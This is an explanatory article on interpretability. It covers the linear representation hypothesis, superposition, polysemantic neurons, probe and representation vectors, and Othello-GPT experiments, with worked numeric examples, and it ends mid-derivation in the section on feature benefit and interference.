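# Features as directions in activation space: superposition and vector arithmetic in neural networks

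## Activations as vectors: the background

Interpretability research studies what neural networks compute between their input and their output. A neural network converts its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights learned in training and outputs a new list of numbers. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the list from one layer is an activation vector. A language model computes one such vector at each layer for each token (a short piece of text, such as a word or part of a word).

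Many researchers treat a concept that a network has learned as a direction in the space of these vectors. For example, one direction might represent "this passage is in French" and another "this character is desperate." According to the linear representation hypothesis, adding vectors in these directions combines the concepts, and scaling a vector up strengthens its concept. Superposition is the further proposal that a network stores more concepts than its vectors have entries by using directions that overlap slightly. The 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a model's internal states as combinations of simpler vectors for specific concepts. Its examples include a word's part of speech, the Golden Gate Bridge, and the awareness of being in an evaluation.

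### From text to vectors and back

Most large language models are transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary ("enzymes" might become "enz" and "ymes"). The model then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, in a table that holds one such list per vocabulary entry. The embedding is the first vector at the token's position.

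The layers then add to it. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other token positions, and an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both compute a vector and add it to the total so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running total the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

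r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) is the attention output, m(i) is the MLP output and r(0) is the embedding. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Since layers only ever add, whatever one layer writes stays in the total until a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do exactly that, freeing room for other information.

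At the first layer, the residual stream holds little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it holds a prediction of the next token, which the model extracts using the unembedding matrix. This matrix contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each token by taking the dot product of its vector with the final residual stream, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

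An invented model with two-number vectors shows the whole process. Suppose the text is "The capital of France is", and follow the position of the last word. Its embedding is (1, 0). Attention adds (1, 2), carrying information over from "France", and an MLP adds (0, 1), so the final vector is (2, 3). If the unembedding vector for "Paris" is (1, 2), its score is 2×1 + 3×2 = 8. With (2, 0) for "London" the score is 4, and with (−1, 1) for "cheese" it is 1. A last step, the softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives "Paris" a probability of about 98% if these are the only candidates. (Real models also rescale the final vector before scoring it.)

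The score of 8 splits exactly into 1 from the embedding, 5 from attention and 2 from the MLP, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. This is the main reason it is natural to look for addition in these models. Elhage and colleagues considered a transformer with no attention or MLP layers, in which the embedding goes straight to the unembedding. Without those layers, the model can learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

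### The vector operations

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the origin to a point on a page. By Pythagoras' theorem, the length of the vector (3, 4) is √(9 + 16) = 5. Vectors with thousands of entries can't be drawn, but they follow the same rules.

The dot product of the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 12 + 12 = 24. A dot product can be large because the vectors point in similar directions or because one of them is long. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the dot product by both lengths. Here it is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The maximum is 1, for vectors that point in exactly the same direction, and the minimum is −1, for vectors that point in opposite directions. Two vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles, when their dot product is 0, as with (3, 4) and (4, −3).

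Projection measures how much of one vector lies along another. For example, the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) has length 1, and its dot product with the vector (5, 0) is 3, so the projection of (5, 0) onto u is 3u, or (1.8, 2.4). Subtracting this projection from (5, 0) leaves (3.2, −2.4), which is orthogonal to u. If u represented a concept, the subtraction would remove everything that a dot product with u could detect.

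A basis is a set of vectors that can be scaled and added to make every vector in the space, each in exactly one way. The usual basis for the plane is (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the vector (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) also form a basis, in which the same vector is 5 times the first plus 0 times the second. Changing the basis changes the vector's coordinates but not the vector itself, and in this second basis only one coordinate is nonzero.

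The operations so far are linear, apart from lengths and cosines, but networks also need a non-linear step because a chain of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. The simplest common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative entry with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so (3, −2) becomes (3, 0). Combined with a fixed offset, called a bias, ReLU can filter out weak signals while keeping strong ones. For example, adding a bias of −0.5 to each entry of (2, 0.3) gives (1.5, −0.2), which ReLU turns into (1.5, 0).

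### A neuron is an axis

An MLP block consists of many neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the residual stream, adds a bias and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU to get its activation. The neuron then multiplies its output weights by that activation, and the block adds the resulting vector to the stream. With a residual stream of (4, 1), input weights of (1, −1) and a bias of −1, the activation is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. If the output weights are (0, 0.5), the neuron adds (0, 1) to the stream.

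The activations of all the neurons in one layer also form a vector, usually with about four times as many entries as the residual stream vector. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) calls the space of such vectors activation space. A layer with 512 neurons has a 512-dimensional activation space, and each neuron is one of its axes.

Those axes are special only in some parts of the network. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so it treats the axes differently from all other directions. Rotating (3, −2) by a quarter turn anticlockwise gives (2, 3), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives (3, 0), which then rotates to (0, 3). The two orders give different results, so rotating the neurons would produce a different network. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged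 basis and usually reserves the word "neuron" for axes of this kind.

The residual stream has no privileged basis. One could rotate the whole stream, adjust every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, and get the same outputs, so there is no reason to expect any single entry to mean anything by itself. Even if every neuron stood for one clear concept, a researcher studying the stream would still have to look for directions, because each neuron would appear there as the direction of its output weights.

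Many current models use gated neurons instead of plain ReLU neurons. A gated neuron takes two readings of the stream, passes one through a non-linear function, and multiplies the two. Its activation can be negative or positive, so *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) counts each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign. The multiplication still happens entry by entry, so the axes remain special.

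### Polysemantic neurons

Early researchers hoped that each axis would carry one concept, and some do. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, and found neurons that respond to curves at one angle and to little else. They also found neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was detecting some property that cats and cars share, they used images that an optimiser had generated to excite the neuron. These contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

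A neuron that responds to several unrelated features of the input is called polysemantic. Language models have such neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. *NeuronScope* (2026) separates the different patterns that single neurons respond to in three more recent open models. On how common the problem is, the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to describe each of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. A short description accounted for more than half of the variation in activation for only 5,203 neurons, under 2%. Some of the failures may reflect limits in GPT-4's ability to write descriptions rather than properties of the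 neurons.

Polysemantic neurons make a computation much harder to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Superposition is one explanation for why training produces neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Bricken and colleagues give another, which needs only one neuron. Suppose four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each determines a different next token. The neuron can only be on or off. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If the neuron fires for A alone, the model can predict the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has to split its probability equally among three tokens, for an average penalty of ¾ × ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron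 fires for either A or B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens. The penalty is then only ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that responds to two features.

Several neurons together may easily isolate a concept that no single neuron does. Suppose that, in a layer with two neurons, a cat face produces the activations (2, 1) and a car front produces (1, 2). The first neuron fires for both, and a car front at double strength gives it the same activation as a cat face. But the dot product with (2, −1) is 3 for the cat face and 0 for a car front at any strength. Olah and colleagues define a direction as this kind of combination of neurons. From about 2020, interpretability researchers increasingly searched for concepts along directions other than those of individual neurons.

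Researchers may have given up too completely on the axes, which correspond to individual neurons. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, that make verbs agree with their subjects, and found that about 200 neurons account for the behaviour almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons had mostly examined the output of the MLP block, which is already in the coordinates of the residual stream and so has no privileged basis. Switching to the neurons' own activations made the set of necessary components about 100 times smaller. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found six neurons in the same model that make it follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The model's predictions hardly changed when they switched off all the other MLP neurons in the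 six layers concerned, except four general-purpose ones. Those four rank among the most important neurons in their layer on more than a fifth of all prompts. Removing any one of the six had almost no effect, so the behaviour depends on them as a group.

That method found a small group of neurons that explained at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of test prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. In the remaining cases, the method may have missed such a group, or the contribution may depend on patterns spread over many neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with the units of a transcoder, a network trained to imitate an MLP block using many rarely active units. When a neuron is at its most active, its meaning is about as clear as a transcoder unit's, but over the neuron's whole range it is noticeably less clear. They also searched for units specific to each of 1,500 two-word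 phrases. The best transcoder unit fired on the phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the best neuron in almost none.

### Sparsity

Most concepts, like two-word phrases, are useful for a model to represent but seldom relevant to a given input. For example, most sentences are about neither cricket nor enzymes, and almost none are about both. Sparsity is the condition that only a few of all possible features are active on any one input.

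In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues define sparsity as the probability S that a feature is zero. With 10,000 features and S = 0.999, an input has 10 active features on average. If the features are independent, any particular pair occurs together about once in a million inputs. Real features are not independent (cricket and umpires, for example, tend to appear together), and some, such as "this text is in English", are active much of the time. Mathematicians often use "sparsity" for the number of active features instead, so a sparser vector has a lower sparsity. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, who point out this confusing usage, assume that active features are far fewer than neurons, and neurons far fewer than features. This assumption is plausible for natural concepts and has some support from known examples, but nobody has a full list of a model's features to check it against.

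Sparsity matters because concepts that rarely occur together can share neurons with little risk of confusion. Whether networks use this depends on how they represent concepts. Is a concept in a trained network a direction, and what would count as evidence? If it is, how can a space with a few thousand dimensions hold so many concepts? How does adding a concept's vector to a model's activations, or subtracting it, change the model's behaviour?

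## What it means to say that a feature is a direction

Testing whether a feature is a direction requires a definition of a feature, and researchers have not agreed on one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions and find a difficulty with each.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes too much. The amount of cat in an image is a function of the image, but so is the amount of cat plus the amount of car, which looks like a mixture of two features rather than a third one. Features were interesting in the first place because the same ones (curves at a given angle, for example) appear in one trained network after another, and this definition leaves that out.

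A narrower definition, which counts only properties that people can understand, leaves out too much. AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein shapes, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet described, and it would be odd for that structure to become a feature only once someone understood it.

Elhage and colleagues had in mind a third definition, in which a feature is a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They admit that this is slightly circular. It is also hard to apply to a property that has so far appeared only in polysemantic neurons, because checking whether it qualifies would require training a larger network.

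Later definitions differ mainly in whether they treat a feature as part of the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) does, defining it as a unit of representation that cannot be split into simpler factors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do too in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, where a feature is a geometric structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, instead define a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, such as how positive its sentiment is. A feature in this sense exists whether or not any model represents it, so whether and how a particular model does is a question for experiments.

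### The hypothesis as an equation

Suppose there are m features, and write z₁ to zₘ for their values on some input. The linear representation hypothesis says that the activation vector x is

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where aᵢ is the representation vector of feature i, which is the same for every input. For example, let "cat" have the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" the vector (0.6, 0.8). If a text has a cat value of 2 and a happy value of 1, then x = 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8).

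Only the step from the feature values to the activation vector has to be linear. Computing the values may take many layers of non-linear computation, for example when the network decides whether a text is sarcastic. Elhage and colleagues are almost certain that features are non-linear functions of the input. Linearity in the last step is still a strong claim, because it means that a given value of the "happy" feature adds the same vector to the activations whether the text is about cats or tax returns.

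Elhage and colleagues described this as features corresponding to directions. Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that their wording had run two claims together. One is that features are one-dimensional, so that a single number times a single fixed vector captures each of them. The other is that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, which has two parts:

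- Composition as addition: when two features are present together, their vectors add.
- Intensity as scaling: when a feature gets stronger, its vector gets longer and keeps its direction.

A feature can meet both conditions and have more than one dimension. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. Such a feature would occupy a plane. Each day would be a ray from the origin, and points further along the ray would represent that day more strongly. Anyone interested only in Tuesday could treat its ray as an ordinary direction.

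Olah considers the claim that features add and scale the more important one. If some features turn out to need several dimensions, most interpretability methods will need only small changes. But if features don't add and scale, many basic questions are open again, including how to interpret a network's weights.

### Writing a feature and reading it back

The equation describes how a network writes features into an activation vector. Later layers, or a researcher, also have to read them out again. Garg and colleagues separate the two. They call the equation linear representation, and they define linear accessibility as the further condition that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with x is close to zᵢ. Substituting the equation for x gives

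bᵢ · x = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ) over all other features j

For the reading to be right, bᵢ · aᵢ must be close to 1, and the sum, which is the interference from other active features, must be close to 0. So a feature's probe vector has to be nearly orthogonal to the representation vectors of the other features, but it doesn't have to point the same way as the feature's own representation vector.

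In the cat and happy example, (1, −0.75) works as the probe vector for "cat" and (0, 1.25) for "happy". With x = (2.6, 0.8), the cat probe gives 2.6 − 0.6 = 2 and the happy probe gives 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, which are the correct values. Projecting x onto the cat representation vector instead gives 2.6. The extra 0.6 comes from "happy", whose representation vector points partly in the same direction as that of "cat".

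The same distinction matters for changing a feature. Adding the happy representation vector (0.6, 0.8) to x gives (3.2, 1.6), for which the probes return cat 2 and happy 2, as intended. Adding the happy probe vector (0, 1.25) instead gives (2.6, 2.05), for which they return cat 1.06 and happy 2.56, so happy is higher than intended and cat has fallen by almost half.

Garg and colleagues prove that the two vectors can differ far more than this. Their construction adds one shared vector to every representation vector and a different shared vector to every probe vector. In a four-dimensional version, two features have representation vectors (1, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 3, 0) and probe vectors (1, 0, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 0, 3). The representation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so a researcher comparing them would probably think the two features mean nearly the same thing. Each feature's probe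 vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with its own representation vector. Each probe still reads its feature perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with that feature's representation vector and 0 with the other's.

This arrangement depends on long vectors (here their length is √10, or about 3.2). Garg and colleagues also show that if no vector may be longer than 1 and the readings must be almost exact, each feature's two vectors nearly coincide and different features are nearly orthogonal. How far apart a feature's two vectors lie in a real model therefore has to be measured. The question comes up with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rebuild activation vectors as sums of a few learned vectors. They learn one set of weights for detecting features and another for rebuilding the activation, and researchers have been unsure which set holds the "true" feature directions.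 On Garg and colleagues' account, a feature has both a probe vector, found in the detection weights, and a representation vector, found in the rebuilding weights.

A linear probe can also recover a feature's value perfectly when the network doesn't represent that value by scaling a fixed vector. Suppose a network stores a feature of value z as the vector (z, z²). The probe vector (1, 0) recovers z exactly, but doubling z from 1 to 2 changes the stored vector from (1, 1) to (2, 4), which points in a different direction. An accurate linear probe is therefore weaker evidence for the equation than it may seem.

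Two features in two dimensions always have exact probe vectors, unless their representation vectors lie on the same line. With a third feature in the same plane, exact probes generally don't exist, because each would have to be orthogonal to the other two features' vectors, and no nonzero vector in the plane is orthogonal to two different directions. Reading the features linearly then involves some interference, and it takes more dimensions than storing them does.

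### Present in the activations, or used by the model

A probe can also read information that the model does not use. Suppose every later layer gives the second entry of x a weight of zero. The happy probe (0, 1.25) would still return the right value, but that value could not affect the output.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers often conflate two claims when they say that a feature is a direction. The first claim, about formation, is that the feature becomes linearly readable somewhere between the input and the activation vector, which researchers test with probes. The second, about use, is that the computation from the activation vector to the output depends on the feature. Testing this requires changing the activation vector and checking whether the output changes as expected from the feature's meaning.

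A successful intervention doesn't show that the direction is the model's only representation of the concept. Barez and colleagues point out that adding or removing one direction can make a language model more or less likely to refuse a request, but the model may also represent refusal in other layers and forms that nobody has found.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Experiments on a small transformer called Othello-GPT show how much can depend on the choice of feature. In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in a line between two of the mover's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model to continue lists of moves such as "A4", using 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data didn't include the board or the rules, but the model's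 top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. A model trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves did almost as well, with 0.02%, so it can't simply have memorised games.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to label each square black, white or empty. Linear probes mislabelled more than 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 27–29% they mislabelled on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer of ReLU neurons got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly.

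In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the same model but changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the current player. Linear probes for these labels were 90.9% accurate at the earliest point tested, 99% about halfway through the eight layers and 99.6% at best. Linear probes for black and white reached only 62–75% in the same comparison.

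A simplified case shows how a linear probe can succeed with the labels "mine" and "yours" but fail with "black" and "white". Suppose that one entry of the activation vector is 1 if the disc on a certain square belongs to the current player ("mine") and −1 if it belongs to the opponent ("yours"). Another entry is 1 if the current player is black and −1 if white. A linear probe can read "mine" or "yours" from the first entry. The colour depends on both entries. A black disc gives (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and a white disc gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1). These points are the corners of a square, with black on one diagonal and white on the other, so no straight line separates the colours. A linear probe therefore can't recover the colour, but a probe with a hidden layer can.

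Tracking discs this way is useful because, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) explains, whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's. The paper also found that linear probes for these labels work even on a single-layer Othello model.

Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the model uses this information. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the current player's, they added their probe's "mine" vector for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" vector gave an average of 0.02 errors. Li and colleagues' method, which adjusts the activations through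 many small steps guided by the non-linear probe, did no better than adding a vector. Editing activations with probe vectors worked here, although the cat and happy example shows that it can fail.

The board representation only partly explains how the model chooses moves. Late in the game, the model often identifies the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where the probes first get all 64 squares right. Editing the board representation still changes the model's predictions late in the game, so Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model has more than one way of finding legal moves. Later work such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) treats the linear board representation as established.

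When a linear probe fails, the network may still represent a closely related feature linearly. Elhage and colleagues had already warned that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. A researcher could therefore defend the hypothesis against any failure by choosing new features afterwards. The new labels in Othello are convincing because they follow from the rules of the game and because predictions based on them matched the results of edits, which played no part in training the probes.

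### Why networks might favour linear codes

Elhage and colleagues argue that training should tend to produce linear codes because they make information easy for later layers to use. Most of the arithmetic in a network is matrix multiplication, and each neuron starts by taking a dot product of its inputs and its weights. If one layer writes a feature along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out with a single set of weights and respond to it consistently. A non-linear code would take extra layers to decode. Elhage and colleagues add that separate directions may help a network generalise beyond the examples it has seen.

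The first premise is safe, but the later steps are less so. Elhage and colleagues accept that a deep network could use its extra layers to decode a non-linear representation. They think this is generally inefficient, but they call that view an intuition. Garg and colleagues also object that the argument treats writing and reading as equivalent, because a feature written along a direction may not be readable with a dot product if too many others are active at the same time. And the argument applies to whatever later layers need, which may not include the concept a researcher has in mind, such as "black" in Othello-GPT.

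A second argument starts from the task of predicting the next token. Write u for a token's unembedding vector and x for the final activation vector. Because the softmax raises e to the power of each score, the ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores:

ln [P(queen) ÷ P(king)] = x · (u_queen − u_king)

So at the last layer, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are exactly a linear reading of x, with the difference between the two unembedding vectors as the probe vector. In the earlier example about the capital of France, the vectors for "Paris" and "London" were (1, 2) and (2, 0). Their difference is (−1, 2), and its dot product with the final vector (2, 3) is 4, so "Paris" is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely as "London".

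This doesn't yet give a direction for gender, because "woman" minus "man" could be a completely different vector from "queen" minus "king". Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to fill this gap in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They assume that hidden yes-or-no concepts underlie every text, and that each token stands for one combination of them, so that "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. From these assumptions, they prove two results.

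The first concerns contexts that leave gender open, such as "The ruler of the kingdom is a". Suppose that in every such context the model gives the same odds of female against male, whatever the other concepts are. Then "queen" minus "king" and "woman" minus "man" have the same dot product with each context's vector, so any difference between them is orthogonal to all of these vectors. The condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but in real text many are not.

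The second result drops that condition and applies to contexts that determine the gender. The wrong token should then have a probability of zero, which a softmax can only approach as the difference in scores grows without limit. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error, therefore keeps lengthening the difference vectors. Jiang and colleagues show that the directions of these vectors converge as they lengthen. The difference vector for each pair of words that differ only in gender has to separate the same two groups of contexts, and gradient descent tends towards the one direction that separates them by the widest margin.

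Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with three to seven concepts. The difference vectors for the same concept had average cosine similarities of at least 0.97. In Llama 2, an open language model, vectors for matching concepts were better aligned than vectors for unrelated ones, but the similarities were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of natural language and suggest that abstract concepts may need more than one dimension.

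The proofs rest on strong simplifications. They assume that each token stands for one combination of concepts, but "bank" can be a business or the side of a river, and the second result covers only one part of the training problem. Lee and colleagues raise a more serious objection, which they list as an open problem. The theory applies to the last layer, where the unembedding acts directly on the activation vector, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in earlier layers. Probes and interventions for sentiment and for political perspective work best in middle layers. In one 28-layer model, those for properties such as truthfulness and refusal work best at layer 15. Several of the known non-linear representations, by contrast, come from the last layer.

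The training data also seem to matter. Lee and colleagues describe work in which Merullo and others tested whether a linear function can turn a model's representation of one thing into its representation of a related thing. It worked for countries and their capitals but not for companies and their chief executives. Linear relations tended to appear where the two things often occur together in the training text. If matrix multiplication alone explained why linear codes arise, we would expect no such difference, so it is at best part of the explanation.

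### A version that could turn out false

"Neural networks represent features as directions" could mean all features, which Lewis Smith called the strong form of the hypothesis, or only some, which he called the weak form. Lee and colleagues credit him with this distinction. A single counterexample refutes the strong form, and they list several. In one, a recurrent network (an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time) stores the positions of tokens in concentric shells.

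The weak form, by contrast, claims only that some features are linear, so finding a nonlinear one doesn't refute it. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis, as most researchers use it, can't be falsified and so isn't a scientific hypothesis. They counted 2 new papers that used the term in 2022 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they reviewed assume the hypothesis to justify using linear tools.

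The criticism is fair, though the weak form does have content. It claims that some features are linear, which needs only one good example, and Othello-GPT provides it. But we can't infer from this claim whether another feature is linear, or whether the same feature is linear in another model.

Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general claim with specific ones. Each must name a model, a location inside it, a feature, a dataset, a measure of error and the maximum error allowed. The feature is linearly represented there if some matrix W and offset b keep the average error of Wx + b on that dataset within the limit. A claim that the model uses the feature must also specify an intervention and the change in output it should produce.

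For example, suppose we test the residual stream halfway through Othello-GPT on held-out games and allow errors on up to 2% of squares. "Mine, yours or empty" passes this test, while "black, white or empty" fails. Both results are informative, and neither depends on the results for other features.

This version also has limits. The first part of the definition tests only whether a feature is linearly readable, so the vector (z, z²) would pass even though it violates the equation. Many researchers also rely on the hypothesis when they use sparse autoencoders to look for features that nobody has identified yet, but a specific claim about one known feature at one layer doesn't justify assuming that the unknown ones are linear too. That would take results from many features, layers and models. Barez and colleagues, who reviewed the evidence as of late 2026, call the hypothesis a useful approximation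 that holds in some settings, not a universal law.

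## Superposition: how more features than dimensions can share a space

A space with m dimensions has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, so if a network represents more than m features, some of their representation vectors must overlap. In a plane, three features generally can't all have exact probe vectors. Under what Elhage and colleagues call the superposition hypothesis, trained networks still store many more features than they have dimensions, with some interference between them.

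Overlapping vectors are of little use if the features can't be told apart. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) therefore also requires that a single decoder be able to recover each feature's value from the activation vector with little error. The paper measures recovery with R², which is 1 when recovery is perfect and 0 when the decoder does no better than always guessing the feature's average value.

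### Polysemantic neurons and ordinary compression

If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to several of them, so superposition in such a layer always produces polysemantic neurons. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026), a survey of the field, gives an example with two features that each have their own neuron. Rotating both feature vectors by 45 degrees turns them into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons now respond to both features, but the vectors are still orthogonal, so taking the dot product of the layer's activation vector with each feature vector recovers that feature's value exactly.

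The survey also describes work by Lecomte and others, which found that some neurons became polysemantic even in networks with enough neurons to give every feature its own. The random starting weights happened to tie several features to one neuron, and training didn't separate them. A polysemantic neuron therefore shows that features are mixed along that axis, but not that the network has run out of dimensions.

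Superposition also differs from ordinary compression methods such as principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the few directions along which the data vary most and discards the rest. PCA works well when the data are redundant. For example, a person's height in inches adds nothing to their height in centimetres, so one number can replace two. Superposition relies on sparsity instead, so it can work even if all the features are independent. If only three of 1,000 independent features are active at a time, each input contains only three nonzero values, and a space with far fewer than 1,000 dimensions may be enough to hold them.

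Compressed sensing is the mathematical study of how to recover sparse vectors from a small number of measurements. Its algorithms can take many steps to find which entries are nonzero. A network layer applies only a matrix multiplication and a simple non-linear function, so results from compressed sensing show what is possible in principle rather than what a layer can do.

### The toy model

Since nobody has a complete list of a real network's features, Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data whose features they had chosen. They assumed that features are sparse, outnumber the neurons and differ in importance. Each input x is a list of n feature values, each of which is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.

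The model squeezes these n values into m dimensions and then tries to restore them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix with m rows and n columns. Its column Wᵢ is the representation vector of feature i, so h is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its value. To read feature i back, the model takes the dot product of Wᵢ with h, adds a bias bᵢ and applies the ReLU. The same vector therefore serves for both writing and reading. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the average of

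I₁(x₁ − x′₁)² + I₂(x₂ − x′₂)² + … + Iₙ(xₙ − x′ₙ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained a linear model that was identical except that it had no ReLU.

With 20 features in five dimensions, the linear model represented the five most important features, each in its own dimension, and left out the other 15, however sparse the data were. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it represented more features, starting with less important ones. At high sparsity, every feature overlapped with others.

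A smaller version of the model had five features of differing importance and two dimensions. With dense data, it represented only the two most important features, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity, it represented the top four as two pairs, with the vectors in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, all five formed a pentagon. Researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and elsewhere reproduced the basic results, and their comments appear alongside the paper.

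### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two features and one dimension, so h is a single number. If W = [1, −1] and both biases are zero, then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| Input (x₁, x₂) | h | Output with ReLU | Output of the linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | (0.8, −0.8) |
| (0, 0.8) | −0.8 | (0, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.8) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) | (0.3, −0.3) |
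| (0.8, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The ReLU model recovers a single active feature perfectly, whatever its value. When both features are active, they partly cancel. If their values are equal, they cancel completely, leaving the same h as an input with no active features, so no decoder could distinguish the two inputs.

Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature's value is uniform between 0 and 1. The ReLU model makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². Both outputs are then too low by the smaller of the two values. In the third row of the table, for example, each is 0.5 too low. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so with two outputs of equal importance, the expected loss is p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3.

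The alternative is W = [1, 0], which stores the first feature perfectly and drops the second. The model then loses the whole value of the second feature whenever it is active. The average square of a value between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so the expected loss is p/3. At p = 0.1, storing both features costs 0.0033 and dropping one costs 0.033, ten times as much. (A model that drops a feature can use the bias to output its average value instead of zero, but this only reduces the loss to 0.031.)

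Without the ReLU, W = [1, −1] is a bad choice. The first output is x₁ − x₂, which is off by x₂, and the second is off by x₁. The expected loss is 2p/3, which for every p is twice the loss from dropping a feature. The linear model makes an error whenever either feature is active, and adding the ReLU limits errors to cases where both are active.

Linear decoders that don't reuse W have this limit too. Shi and colleagues analyze the same arrangement with features that are either 0 or 1, and find that the best linear decoder has an R² of exactly ½ for each feature, however rare the features are. The ReLU decoder's R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and approaches 1 as p falls. A linear probe can therefore score poorly on a feature that a non-linear layer could recover almost perfectly.

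### Feature benefit against interference

For models of any size, Elhage and colleagues describe training as a balance between two terms. In the linear model, the loss behaves like

the sum of Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² over all features i, plus the sum of Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)² over all pairs i ≠ j

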